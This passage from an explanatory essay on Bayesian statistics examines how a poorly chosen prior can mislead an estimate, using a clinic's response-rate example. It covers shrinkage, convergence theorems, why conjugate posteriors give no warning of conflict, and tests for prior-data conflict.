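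Estimating the prior from the group offers some protection. A 1961 theorem by Willard James and Charles Stein guarantees that a rule of this kind has a lower total expected squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are, provided there are at least four cases and their errors are normal. The guarantee applies only to the total, not to each case. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten cases, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. Over 1,000 runs, the rule reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved all nine ordinary cases, but the error for the outlying case rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

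Efron and Morris calculated that, with 18 players, the expected squared error for one player could be as much as 4.60 times that of the player's own average. The error is limited because a very extreme player widens the spread of the group, which weakens the estimated prior. There is no such limit on the error when the analyst fixes the prior in advance. In the worked example, the error at d = 4 is more than ten times that of the data alone, and it keeps growing with the square of the distance.

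### How good a prior has to be

The break-even formula can also be used in reverse, to test priors. In 1994 the statisticians Samaniego and Reneau asked which priors would beat the best estimator that ignores prior information, judging only by closeness to the truth. Samaniego (2010), in *Fatherly Advice*, calls this a "threshold problem" and recalls that the question of when to be a Bayesian had long seemed elusive to him.

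Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, set out the answer. Let a be the weight on the data, which is 1 − w. The prior wins if and only if

d²/s² < (1 + a)/(1 − a)

This is the same condition as d² < s² + 2t², but it separates the analyst's guess from the weight the analyst gives it. The right-hand side is never below 1, so a guess within one standard error of the truth improves the estimate at any weight. The right-hand side also has no upper limit as a approaches 1, so even a very bad guess improves the estimate if its weight is small enough. A guess three standard errors from the truth improves it if the data have more than 80% of the weight. Neath and Langenfeld conclude that a prior makes the estimate worse only when the Bayesian is both "misguided" and "stubborn", that is, makes a poor guess and gives it too much weight.

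In the earlier example, the clinic's guess of 0.30 had five-sixths of the weight, so it would improve the estimate only if it was within about 1.2 standard errors of the true response rate. If the true rate is 0.60, the guess is 2.7 standard errors away, and the expected squared error is about five times that of an estimate from the clinic's own data alone. The same guess would have improved the estimate if the analyst had given the 100 past patients the weight of six or fewer.

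Samaniego tested priors by asking 99 students what share of the 758 pages in Somerset Maugham's novel *Of Human Bondage* began with a word of six or more letters. Each student gave a guess and a weight for it, to be combined with a random sample of ten pages. The true share was 30%. According to Neath and Langenfeld, 88 of the 99 priors beat the sample alone, and 66 of the guesses were accurate enough to beat it without any data. Of the 33 students with worse guesses, 22 still beat the sample because they gave their guesses modest weight.

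This is encouraging evidence for subjective priors, but the sample they had to beat was small. A sample of ten pages has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points, so any guess between about 16% and 44% was sure to win. With 100 pages, that range would shrink to between 26% and 34%. Counting wins also ignores their size. Neath and Langenfeld present one student, who guessed 73% but gave the data 80% of the weight, as a success for sensible weighting. By their formula, that student's expected squared error was only 1% below the sample's. The students also had no misleading past cases to make them overconfident, as an analyst with a hundred records from the wrong population might.

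Neath and Langenfeld extended the contest to 95% intervals, and 90 of the 99 students won. Their scoring penalizes an interval for its length and for how far it misses the truth. The penalty for a near miss is small, so an interval can win by being short. Fourteen of the winning intervals had coverage below 95%, the lowest being 69%. In the worked example, the interval at d = 1 also scores better than the standard one, by about 0.09 to 0.12, although it misses the truth a third of the time. It may suit someone who wants a good rough range, but a regulator who reads "95%" as a promise about errors would score it differently.

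### The subjectivist reply

A subjectivist can object that all these calculations assume a particular true value, which nobody knows. Given the analyst's data and beliefs, the posterior mean has the smallest expected error. It would do badly at d = 1.5, but the analyst considered that value very unlikely. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a critical forum post, attributes a strong version of this view to the physicist E. T. Jaynes and to many philosophers of science. On that view, you only need to express your beliefs as a prior, and Bayesian inference will give you the optimal decision.

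The objection is partly right. No estimator is best at every true value, and using the data alone means accepting a larger error in the typical case to protect against the worst one. De Luca (2025) also notes in *Bayesian Estimation of the Normal Location Model* that almost any Bayes estimator is admissible, meaning that no other estimator is at least as accurate everywhere and more accurate somewhere. But admissibility is a weak recommendation, because even an analyst who ignored all data and always answered 0.30 would have an admissible estimator. No other estimator can match its zero error when the true value is 0.30.

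The optimality proof calculates expected error using the analyst's own posterior, so it can't show whether the prior describes the cases that actually turn up. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* similarly notes that how a procedure performs in repeated use does not depend on the motive for it. That performance affects patients and regulators, whatever the analyst believed. *Improved Multiple Confidence Intervals via Thresholding Informed by Prior Information* (2019) warns, based on simulations, that a method can fail drastically under a wrong prior, so testing it only under the right one is not enough.

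Sometimes the prior does describe the cases. Efron tells of a physicist pregnant with twin boys who asked him how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had said that a third of twins are. Identical twins are always the same sex, while fraternal twins are the same sex only half the time, so learning that both are boys doubles the odds that they are identical, from 1:2 to 1:1. The doctor's figure was based on perhaps millions of births, and nobody had reason to think this pregnancy unusual. In his rejoinder, Efron asks how we would feel if the doctor had seen only three pairs of twins, two of them fraternal. He writes that assuming a prior amounts to claiming an infinite number of relevant past cases, and that this can lead to "a certain reckless optimism".

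Suppose that in the worked example nine cases in ten follow the prior, and the tenth is an unusual case that the prior leaves out, at a distance of 1.5. The average squared error rises from 0.2 to 0.33, which is still a third of the error without a prior. But the average coverage of the 95% intervals falls to 86%, and nearly all the intervals for the unusual cases miss the true value. If the tenth case lies at a distance of 4 instead, the average error is 1.2, so the prior does worse than no prior even on average, which is the standard subjectivists prefer.

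The subjectivist's best answer, which is right, is that an analyst who thought such cases possible should have used a wider prior. The childhood cancer trials suggest how much wider. If the clinic's Beta(30,70) prior described how far response rates usually drift, only about 12% of predictions would miss by 10 percentage points or more, even with chance variation in groups of about 110 patients. In the trials, 38% did. If the clinic's rate drifts as much as the rates in those trials, its 100 past patients should count as about 17, which raises the estimate from 0.35 to 0.46. If the true rate is 0.60, the expected squared error would still be about twice that of using the clinic's new data alone, down from five times.

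## Why the posterior gives no warning, and how much data corrects it

With the standard formulas, the posterior is usually no wider when new data contradict the prior than when they confirm it, though it ought to be. An analyst who has picked the wrong past cases therefore usually can't tell from the posterior's width.

### Contradictory data still narrow the posterior

In the clinic example, the Beta(30,70) prior has a standard deviation of 0.046. If 6 of the 20 new patients had responded, matching the 30% rate in the old records, the posterior standard deviation would have been 0.042. The clinic actually saw 12 responses, which gives 0.043. The analyst is therefore more certain after seeing data that conflict with the prior than before seeing any data, and almost as certain as if the data had matched the prior exactly.

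More extreme results don't change this. If all 20 patients had responded, the posterior standard deviation would be 0.045, still below the prior's. If none had responded, which has a probability of about 1 in 600 under the prior, the posterior standard deviation would be 0.039, lower than after the perfect match.

Walter (2015), in *Bayesian Inference and Prior-Data Conflict*, gives a sharper pair of cases. In the first, the prior is Beta(6,2), with a mean of 0.75, and 12 of 16 new trials (75%) succeed. In the second, the prior is Beta(2,6), with a mean of 0.25, and all 16 trials succeed. Adding the counts gives Beta(18,6) both times, with a mean of 0.75 and a 95% credible interval from about 0.56 to 0.90. Two analysts with these priors would report the same estimate with the same confidence, even though one predicted the results accurately and the other was badly wrong. Walter notes in a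 2013 dissertation that nobody can tell from such a posterior whether the prior and the data conflicted.

### What causes the problem

Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Bayesian Linear Regression*, traced this behaviour to conjugate priors, which keep the same mathematical form after updating. Analysts often use conjugate priors, such as the beta prior for a rate and the normal prior for an average, when data are scarce. Walter and Augustin thought most statisticians would expect a conflict to increase the posterior variance, but showed that it does not in two of the most common models.

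With a conjugate prior, the posterior depends only on the combined totals of old and new observations. For a rate, if the prior counts as n₀ observations and there are n new ones, then

posterior variance = m(1 − m)/(n₀ + n + 1)

where m is the posterior mean. The denominator grows with every new observation, whatever the result. The numerator depends only on where the estimate ends up, and it can never exceed 1/4. In Walter and Augustin's example, the prior has a mean of 0.25 and counts as 5 observations, and then 10 out of 10 new observations are successes. The estimate jumps from 0.25 to 0.75. Since m(1 − m) is the same for both values, the variance simply falls, from 1/32 to 3/256.

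The variance can also rise, but only when the estimate moves towards 1/2. For instance, a Beta(2,98) prior has a standard deviation of 0.014, and 12 successes in 20 trials raise it to 0.029. This increase doesn't show that the data conflicted with the prior, because another analyst could reach the same Beta(14,106) posterior from a prior and data that agreed closely.

The normal model is even less responsive. Its posterior variance is 1/(1/τ² + 1/s²), which contains neither the prior mean nor the observed value, so it does not depend on the distance between them. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the observed value is 6, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is then 3, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.4, which excludes both the prior mean and the observed value. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) calls this an "undesirable compromise",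 because the posterior is consistent with neither source. It happens because both normal curves fall so steeply in their tails that their product peaks in between. Some priors with heavier tails behave differently.

Walter and Augustin did find that the posterior reacts slightly in linear regression, which predicts an outcome from several variables, when the amount of noise in the data is also unknown. A large gap between the prior and the data raises the estimated noise, which widens the posterior. But the posterior widens by the same factor for every variable, even if the prior was wrong about only one, so the analyst can't tell which variable the prior was wrong about.

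A subjectivist can again reply that if the clinic's rate really came from a Beta(30,70) distribution, a count of 12 would be mostly luck. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, object that when the prior and the data conflict, it is unclear which deserves more trust, and a small variance then gives "a false sense of certainty". Their objection applies to the clinic because its prior leaves out any doubt that the old patients resemble the new ones.

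Critics of the compromise disagree about what should replace it. Walter and Coolen want more cautious conclusions, while *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* assumes that the data are trustworthy and therefore argues that the conflicting prior should lose its influence. A clinic that suspects its records, perhaps because one doctor counted responses too generously, would have reason to prefer the more cautious conclusions.

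The effective sample size is misleading for the same reason. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior--likelihood discordance* (2014) calls a prior's stated size "nominal", because the information the prior adds depends on how far it conflicts with the data. If the clinic's true rate is 0.60, the estimate from the prior and 20 patients has an expected squared error of about 0.063. The clinic could do as well with four patients and no prior, so using records nominally worth 100 patients has in effect lost it 16.

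### How many new patients it takes

More data will eventually correct the estimate. If the observed rate matches the true one, then

remaining error = initial error × n₀/(n₀ + n)

The clinic's prior estimate is off by 0.30 and carries as much weight as data from 100 patients. If exactly 60% of new patients respond, it takes 500 of them to cut the error to 0.05. The table shows how slowly the estimate approaches 0.60.

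| New patients | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.38 to 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| 2,900 | 0.59 | 0.57 to 0.61 |

The interval first includes 0.60 after about 860 patients. With 20 patients, it could not have included 0.60, because its upper end would have been about 0.50 even if every patient had responded.

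The prior's effect shrinks with each new patient, but the estimate from the clinic's data alone also becomes more accurate, and at first it improves faster. The expected squared error with the prior is about five times that of the data alone after 20 patients, nearly ten times after 100, about six times after 500, and still about double after 2,900. Relative to using the data alone, the prior does the most harm when the number of new patients is about equal to the number the prior counts for.

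The number of new patients needed is proportional to the prior's weight. If the analyst had counted the 100 old patients as 17, as the drift in the childhood cancer trials suggested, the estimate would have reached 0.55 after 85 new patients instead of 500.

### What the convergence theorems prove

Bayesians often say that the data eventually "wash out" the prior, and several theorems support this. The standard versions of these theorems assume that the model of the data is correct, which for the clinic means that patients respond independently at one fixed rate.

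Joseph Doob proved the earliest general result on posterior convergence in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) sets out its conditions: the true value is drawn from the analyst's prior, the observations are independent given that value, and different values produce different patterns of data. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates ever more tightly around the truth as the data accumulate. The proof uses the fact that an analyst's current estimate is also their best forecast of their later estimates. A sequence of estimates with this property converges with probability 1, and it converges to the true value because unlimited data identify that value.

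Doob's theorem allows exceptions as long as the prior gives them zero probability in total. A prior that puts all its probability on a single value therefore satisfies the theorem but fails at every other value. Miller thinks critics who stress this example miss the point, because a well-chosen prior in a model with a few unknowns can reduce the exceptions to a set of zero length or volume. But he accepts that we can't tell from the theorem whether a particular value is an exception. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), the theorem may be all that a Bayesian needs, but a frequentist requires more of the prior.

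In 1963, David Freedman showed that if each observation has a finite number of possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the true value exactly when the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of that value, however small. Every beta prior does this for all rates between 0 and 1, so the clinic would eventually get the right answer from any of them. Freedman also showed that with infinitely many possible outcomes, for any true hypothesis and any false one, there is a prior that doesn't rule out the true hypothesis but makes the analyst ever more certain of the false one.

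David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people have different priors but give zero probability to the same events, each should be certain that their predictions of future data will become practically identical as they see the same evidence. This partly answers the complaint that priors are merely personal. But two people who both rule out the truth can also come to agree on a wrong answer.

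By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. This distribution is centred on the estimate from the data alone, and its width no longer depends on the prior. A 95% credible interval then also works as a 95% confidence interval. The theorem applies to smooth models with a fixed number of unknowns, provided the true value isn't at the edge of the possible range and the prior density is continuous and positive at that value.

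The clinic would need far more data to reach that agreement. If the true rate is 0.60, the 95% credible interval from 500 patients would contain it less than a third of the time. Coverage would reach 92% only with about 15,000 patients. The interval takes much longer to become reliable than the estimate does to become roughly right, because the prior's pull has to become small compared with the standard error, which is also shrinking.

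### Why a zero probability never recovers

All of these theorems fail for a value that the prior rules out completely. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and zero times anything is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 only to statements that are true or false as a matter of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

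Suppose the clinic's analyst is sure that the rate can't be above 0.50 and cuts the prior off there. This barely changes the prior, since Beta(30,70) gives higher rates a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. If 3,000 of 5,000 new patients then respond, the uncut prior gives an estimate of about 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.007. The cut prior gives a posterior with about 98% of its probability between 0.498 and 0.500. This posterior is many times narrower because the data favor rates above the limit, which concentrates the probability just below it. Further evidence that the limit is wrong would make the posterior even narrower.

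A very small probability behaves differently from zero. Suppose another analyst considers only two possible rates, 0.30 and 0.60, and gives 0.60 one chance in a million. Each response doubles the odds in favour of 0.60, and each non-response multiplies them by 4/7. If 60% of patients respond, the two rates become equally likely after about 72 patients. Under the Beta(30,70) prior, the estimate takes 500 patients to reach 0.55, because the prior spreads its probability smoothly around 0.30 and the estimate moves through the values in between. An analyst who gives a little probability to the new clinic being different can therefore change their mind much sooner.

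Statisticians disagree about whether zero probabilities are a serious problem in practice. In a 2015 blog exchange, *Continuing the discussion on truncation, Bayesian convergence and testing of priors*, a commenter named Matloff complained that Bayesians promote the idea that data eventually outweigh the prior without mentioning this exception, even though a leading textbook is full of priors with hard limits. Another commenter, Alan, replied that nobody had claimed otherwise, and compared a false limit to starting a proof with "assume 3 is an even number". Alan is right about the mathematics, but assuming that 3 is even soon leads to a contradiction that exposes the mistake, whereas the clinic's analyst will get a very precise estimate with no sign that the limit is false.

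### Belot's charge of overconfidence

Under Doob's theorem, the analyst's own prior assigns probability 1 to eventually finding the truth. Earlier philosophers had pointed out that this shows only what Bayesians must believe about themselves. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) goes further and argues that having to believe this is a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality.

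An observer sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is a single block that repeats forever. Any finite stretch is compatible with either answer. If the observer is open-minded, meaning that more digits could always change their mind, an opponent can keep them from ever settling on an answer. The opponent shows digits that make repetition seem more likely than not, breaks the pattern until the observer changes their mind, then starts a longer repeating pattern, and so on without end.

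Belot proves that for every open-minded prior, such troublesome strings are typical in a topological sense. Non-Bayesian methods have the same difficulty. Belot objects only that a Bayesian has to give zero probability to failing. The thought "this is my best method, but it might fail forever" seems sensible, but it is incoherent by Bayesian standards.

Every false hypothesis about the string is eventually refuted by an observed digit. This distinguishes the troublesome strings from far-fetched sceptical scenarios, like the idea that all experience is a dream, though Belot expects some Bayesians to dismiss them as such. Other Bayesians might ban open-minded priors for such problems, which Belot finds strange because a scientist watching a possibly chaotic moon could reasonably think that no finite record will show for certain whether its motion repeats. A ban also wouldn't be enough, because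 for every Bayesian weather forecaster, open-minded or not, there are topologically typical sequences of snowy and dry days on which the forecasts stay badly calibrated, and the forecaster necessarily gives these zero probability too.

A set can be typical in the topological sense and still have probability zero. If you toss a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which it does so are topologically atypical. A Bayesian can therefore deny that a topologically typical set must have positive probability.

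Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. This rule says that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events will happen equals the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who reject it can doubt that they will converge. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), Nielsen and Stewart defended Belot against a different reply, by Cisewski and colleagues, which they thought had attacked a version of the argument with stronger conditions than Belot accepts. They offered a more compelling version of the argument, modelled on de Finetti's case that nobody should be obliged to accept countable additivity.

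*Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the modest probabilities proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, which is arguably worse than never converging. A later reply, *Pride and Probability*, finds that convergence is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains some problems for which convergence is not typical. These results seem to limit Belot's objection but not remove it.

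With enough patients, the clinic will still almost certainly find the true response rate. Belot agrees that convergence is practically guaranteed when estimating a coin's bias, and estimating a response rate is mathematically the same task. But the clinic faces a more ordinary version of the problem while it has few patients. Before treating anyone, the analyst with the Beta(30,70) prior gives a 95% probability that the credible interval from the first 20 patients will contain the true rate, yet if that rate is 0.60, the interval has no chance of containing it.

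### Why the long run doesn't help the clinic

The theorems describe what happens as the data grow without limit, but they do not bound the error after 20 patients. A Beta(3000,7000) prior satisfies the same conditions as Beta(30,70), but the estimate would then need 50,000 new patients to reach 0.55. However large a sample the clinic collects, some prior meets every condition and is strong enough that the data would barely change the estimate.

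A clinic with 500 patients of its own could estimate its rate to within about four percentage points without the old records. The theorems offer little reassurance until the clinic has so much data that it hardly needs the prior.

If the clinic treats 20 patients a year, it will take 25 years to see 500. The analysis assumes one fixed rate, but the rate may change over that time. The earliest patients may then be as poor a guide as the old records, and the estimate would average over conditions that no longer exist.

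The clinic already has one sign of trouble, because 12 or more responses in 20 would happen only about 1 time in 200 if the true rate were 30%. The analyst has to make that comparison before adding the counts together, because the posterior keeps only the totals.

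## Testing whether the prior and the data conflict

Before combining the clinic's results with the old records, the analyst can work out what results the prior predicts and compare them with the clinic's. Statisticians call it prior-data conflict when the prior puts most of its probability on parameter values that make the observed data surprising.

### How the test works

The analyst starts from the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible result before the data come in. It is easiest to picture as a simulation. Draw a response rate from the Beta(30,70) prior, generate 20 patients who respond at that rate, count the responders, and repeat many times. For a beta prior, the probability of t responders has an exact formula:

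p(t) = C(20,t) × B(30 + t, 90 − t) / B(30,70)

Here C(20,t) is the number of ways to choose which t patients respond, and B(a,b) is the area under the curve θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1).

| Responders among 20 | Probability under the prior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.0109 |
| 2 | 0.0364 |
| 3 to 9 | 0.8867 |
| 10 | 0.0373 |
| 11 | 0.0172 |
| 12 | 0.0068 |
| 13 or more | 0.0031 |

The observed result, 12 responders, has a probability of 0.0068. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more likely than that one, which are 0 responders and 12 or more. The total, about 0.011, is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this surprising if both the prior and the model of the data are right.

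The statistician George Box proposed this kind of test in 1980. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, explain it by splitting the joint distribution of the unknown quantity and the data into two factors:

p(θ, y) = p(θ | y) × p(y)

The analyst uses the first factor, the posterior, for estimation and the second, the prior predictive distribution, to criticize the model. Bailey and Box think the posterior is worth using only if the analyst finds nothing wrong with the model.

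They apply this test to a textbook example in which the prior mean is 2 and ten observations average 4.2. The test finds no conflict, even though the gap looks large, because the prior has only a tenth of the weight of one observation and so predicts a very wide range of averages.

A strict Bayesian may dislike the p-value because it depends on results that never occurred, such as 13 responders, while Bayes' rule uses only the observed data. Box (1982), in *Ecumenism in statistics*, replied that science needs two kinds of inference. He thought that Bayes' rule completely solves estimation but that criticism needs frequentist reasoning. In the clinic, Bayes' rule can show which response rates fit the 12 responses better, but the posterior doesn't show whether the prior predicted a result like that.

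### Testing the data model first

Box's overall check can fail because of the prior or because of the data model, which here assumes independent patients with one fixed rate. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) separate these causes by testing the data model first, because asking whether the prior favours the right rate makes little sense if no fixed rate describes the patients. If the data model passes, they test the prior using a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that still determines the shape of the likelihood.

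For the clinic, that summary is the number of responders. Suppose the first 12 patients had all responded and the last 8 had not. Only two of the 125,970 possible orders of 12 responses and 8 non-responses put all of one kind before all of the other, so the analyst should suspect that the rate changed partway through. But under the data model every order is equally likely whatever the rate, so the order is not evidence against any prior. Evans and Moshonov prove more generally that once the sufficient statistic is known, the probability of the remaining details does not depend on the prior.

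Testing the summary instead of the complete list of results can reverse the conclusion. Suppose none of the 20 patients had responded. Each patient is more likely not to respond than to respond, so 20 non-responses is the most probable list. Box's overall check, applied to complete lists, would give a p-value of 1. But only one list has no responders, while 38,760 lists have six. The test gives a p-value of 0.002 when applied to the number of responders, which correctly marks the result as surprising.

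Evans and Moshonov illustrate their test with a Beta(5,20) prior, the same prior the clinic would get from its 25 local patients. Nine successes in ten trials give a p-value of about 0.0001, and one success in ten gives 0.74. With a flat prior the p-value is always 1, because every count is equally likely in advance. In their view, a prior must meet this condition to be called noninformative.

The flat prior can fail the same test if the study has a different stopping rule. Suppose a clinic treats patients until one responds, and the first response comes from the 40th patient. The p-value is then 1/40, or 0.025. If the clinic had planned to treat exactly 40 patients and one had responded, the p-value would be 1, although the posterior is the same in both cases. Evans and Moshonov answer that a flat prior isn't sensible under the first plan, because it treats a response rate of zero as possible,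 and the clinic would never stop at that rate. A Bayesian who thinks stopping rules are irrelevant to the evidence probably won't accept this.

### Other ways to measure surprise

An analyst can also measure how much the data changed the prior. In *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) measure this change with a family of formulas that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the posterior, of the logarithm of the posterior density divided by the prior density. They then calculate how often data generated from the prior would produce a change at least as large.

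In the clinic, 12 responses give a divergence of 0.58, compared with 0.008 for the 6 expected under the prior. Only 0 responses or more than 12 would change the prior more, so the p-value is again 0.011. For a normal prior and normal data, the two tests always agree. For response rates they can differ, and one version of the divergence test can even indicate a conflict with a flat prior. If none of 40 patients responded, it would give a p-value of 2/41, just under 0.05, which Nott and colleagues admit seems strange.

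*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of whether a slightly different prior would have predicted the data better. The analyst places the prior in a wider family, indexed by a number γ, and calculates the score, which is the rate at which the log probability of the observed data changes as γ moves away from the value that gives the original prior. Comparing the score with its distribution under the original prior gives a p-value.

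For the clinic, the family of priors could run from Beta(30,70) to the flat prior. Moving a tenth of the way towards the flat prior would raise the predicted probability of 12 responses by about 6% and lower that of 6 responses by about 1%. The p-value is 0.010, almost the same as before.

The advantage of the score test is that the analyst can choose a family to look for a particular fault. For instance, a prior may have the right centre and width but make very large effects too rare, and a family that varies only the tails can detect this. But each additional family the analyst tries is another test, with another chance of a false alarm.

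Many analysts instead compare the data with predictions from the posterior. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, warn that such checks are too lenient because the same data help to make the predictions. In the clinic, the 12 responses have pulled the posterior up to 0.35, so their p-value under its predictions is 0.046 instead of 0.011.

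### Finding the source of a conflict

Large studies often combine many sources of evidence, and a single p-value can't show which ones conflict. Presanis and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, address this by "node-splitting". The analyst splits one unknown quantity in the model into two copies, divides the evidence between them, and computes a posterior for each. The analyst then draws many pairs of values, one from each posterior, and records the share in which the first is larger. The p-value is twice that share or twice the remainder, whichever is smaller.

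In the clinic example, one copy of the response rate would use only the old records and the other only the 20 new patients, and the p-value would again be about 0.01. The method is more useful when there are many sources. Presanis and colleagues re-examined a model that combined 12 sources of data on HIV among women attending prenatal clinics. They compared each source with the estimate of the same quantity from the other 11. Two studies clearly conflicted with the rest. One measured how many women had recently injected drugs (12 of 882), and the other measured how many such women had HIV (10 of 473).

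They also studied a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in England. They compared blood tests for past infection and a prior for the share of infected people who develop symptoms with data on severe cases and official estimates based on visits to doctors. The two sets of evidence conflicted for children. For adults, the blood samples were so small that the test found no conflict. The combined model pushed the share of infected people with symptoms down to an implausibly low range. It didn't obviously fit the data badly, so an analyst who checked only the fit could have missed the problem.

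Testing every part of a model produces false alarms. In a third example, Presanis and colleagues compared the growth of each of 30 rats with that of the other 29, and one rat stood out, with a p-value between 0.003 and 0.006. The simplest correction for 30 tests multiplies these figures by 30, giving 0.09 to 0.18, which is no longer convincing. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) addresses this problem because analysts often don't know in advance where to look for conflict in a complex model. Yang and colleagues combine node-splitting with the score test, so that the analyst can choose which kind of conflict to look for and where.

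### Small samples and arbitrary thresholds

A small study rarely reveals a conflict, because chance alone could explain a large gap between the prior and the data. The table shows what would happen if the clinic's true rate were 0.60 and the analyst treated a p-value below 0.05 as a conflict.

| New patients | p-value if exactly 60% respond | Chance of detecting the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 34% |
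| 10 | 0.089 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.011 | 76% |

The test is weakest in the smallest study, where the prior has the most influence. Smaller departures from the prior are even harder to detect. If the true rate were 0.45, the test would find a conflict in only about a quarter of studies with 20 patients, but the 95% credible interval from the Beta(30,70) prior would miss the true rate about 98% of the time. Passing the test therefore gives a clinic little reason to trust its prior.

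According to Evans and Jang's *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2011), as data accumulate, the p-value settles at the prior probability of all values whose prior density is no higher than that of the true value. If the clinic's true rate were 0.40, the p-value would settle at about 0.03. So even unlimited data show only how far out in the prior's tails the truth lies, and someone still has to decide how far out counts as a conflict.

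Analysts commonly set the limit at 0.05, the default in *bayprior* (Penn, 2026), a software package that checks priors for clinical trials. Penn notes that such tests usually lack the statistical power for yes-or-no decisions, so the package also reports the p-value in bits. Each bit adds as much surprise as one more head in a row from a fair coin. The clinic's result is 6.4 bits, a little more surprising than six heads in a row. The package prints other measures too, but Penn points out that they all depend on the same distance between prior and data, so they aren't separate evidence.

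The clinic example shows that the cutoff is arbitrary. If the analyst counts the 100 old patients as 20, the p-value is 0.044 and the prior fails. Counting them as 17, as the drift in the childhood cancer trials suggested, raises the p-value to 0.052, and the prior passes. The estimates are nearly the same, 0.45 and 0.46. Evans and Jang let the cutoff depend on the application, which is reasonable because a missed conflict matters more when choosing a dose than when planning waiting-room seating.

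A real conflict can also be unimportant, because enough data outweigh any prior that doesn't rule out the truth. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the answer with the one from a noninformative prior and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter. For the clinic, the most probable rate is 0.35 with the old records and 0.60 with a flat prior, and a difference of 0.25 is far too large to ignore. By their formula, about 1,280 new patients would be enough to keep the difference below 0.05, whatever the results.

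### A conflict between two models

Andrew Gelman disputes the suggestion in the term "prior-data conflict" that the data are a fixed standard for judging the prior, in a blog post titled *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data model*. The data can contradict the prior only through a model that connects them to the question of interest, and the error may be in that model rather than in the prior.

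His example is the "Mississippi miracle". The state changed its education policy about a decade ago, and its fourth-graders' reading scores then rose strikingly while national scores stayed flat and later fell. Sceptics pointed to a long history of dramatic educational improvements that turned out to come from selecting which students took the test or manipulating the data.

To use that history as a prior, a sceptic has to treat Mississippi's policy as a random draw from all school reforms. Someone impressed by the scores has to assume they measure reading ability without bias and would have stayed roughly stable without the policy. Either assumption could be false. Part of the debate was about how many children Mississippi had held back in third grade or earlier. If weak readers repeat third grade, they don't take the fourth-grade test that year, and the average can rise without any child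 reading better. A test for conflict would confirm that the history and the scores disagree but couldn't settle which assumption to give up.

The clinic may have the same problem. Suppose its true response rate is 30%, but its doctors mistakenly record three in seven non-responders as responders. The clinic would also record a 60% response rate. The test result would point to a faulty prior, although the prior is exactly right. The estimate of 0.35 would be much closer to the truth than the clinic's 0.60. Testing the data model first, as Evans and Moshonov recommend, wouldn't help, because careless recording may not leave an unusual pattern in the order of the results.

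### What to do after a failed test

When the prior and the data conflict, Evans and Moshonov prefer to collect more data. They find it hard to justify changing the prior just to remove the conflict, though they accept a noninformative prior as one possible replacement. A subjectivist might keep the original prior, since a surprising result doesn't prove that the prior beliefs were unreasonable. Evans and Moshonov allow this, but point out that other people who use the results would still want to know about the conflict.

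The usual objection to changing the prior is that it uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. *Avoiding prior data conflict in regression models via mixture priors* says that in the standard Bayesian workflow the analyst chooses the prior without reference to the data, and argues for going beyond that workflow.

The clinic example shows that the objection matters in practice. Suppose the analyst plans to keep the Beta(30,70) prior if the p-value is 0.05 or more and to switch to a flat prior otherwise. With 10 responders in 20, the analyst keeps the prior and the estimate is 0.33, but with 11, the analyst switches and the estimate is 0.55. One more responder moves the estimate by 21 percentage points, and no result can give an estimate between the two.

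If the true rate is 0.45, the analyst switches to the flat prior only when the clinic has had unusually good results, so the estimates after a switch average about 0.58. The intervals from this procedure contain the true rate 23% of the time, which is better than the 2% from always keeping the old records but far below the 95% a reader would expect. A reader can't tell from the posterior after a switch that the analyst chose the flat prior because of the data.

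Nott and colleagues (2019) reply that the right response depends on why the conflict occurred. They imagine an analyst who bases a prior on an earlier experiment, finds that it conflicts with the new data, investigates, and discovers that the earlier data were misreported. The analyst then builds a new prior from the corrected figures. The new data prompted the investigation, but the correction would have been right whatever the new data had shown. Nott and colleagues see no problem with such a change, though they admit that not every case is so clear.

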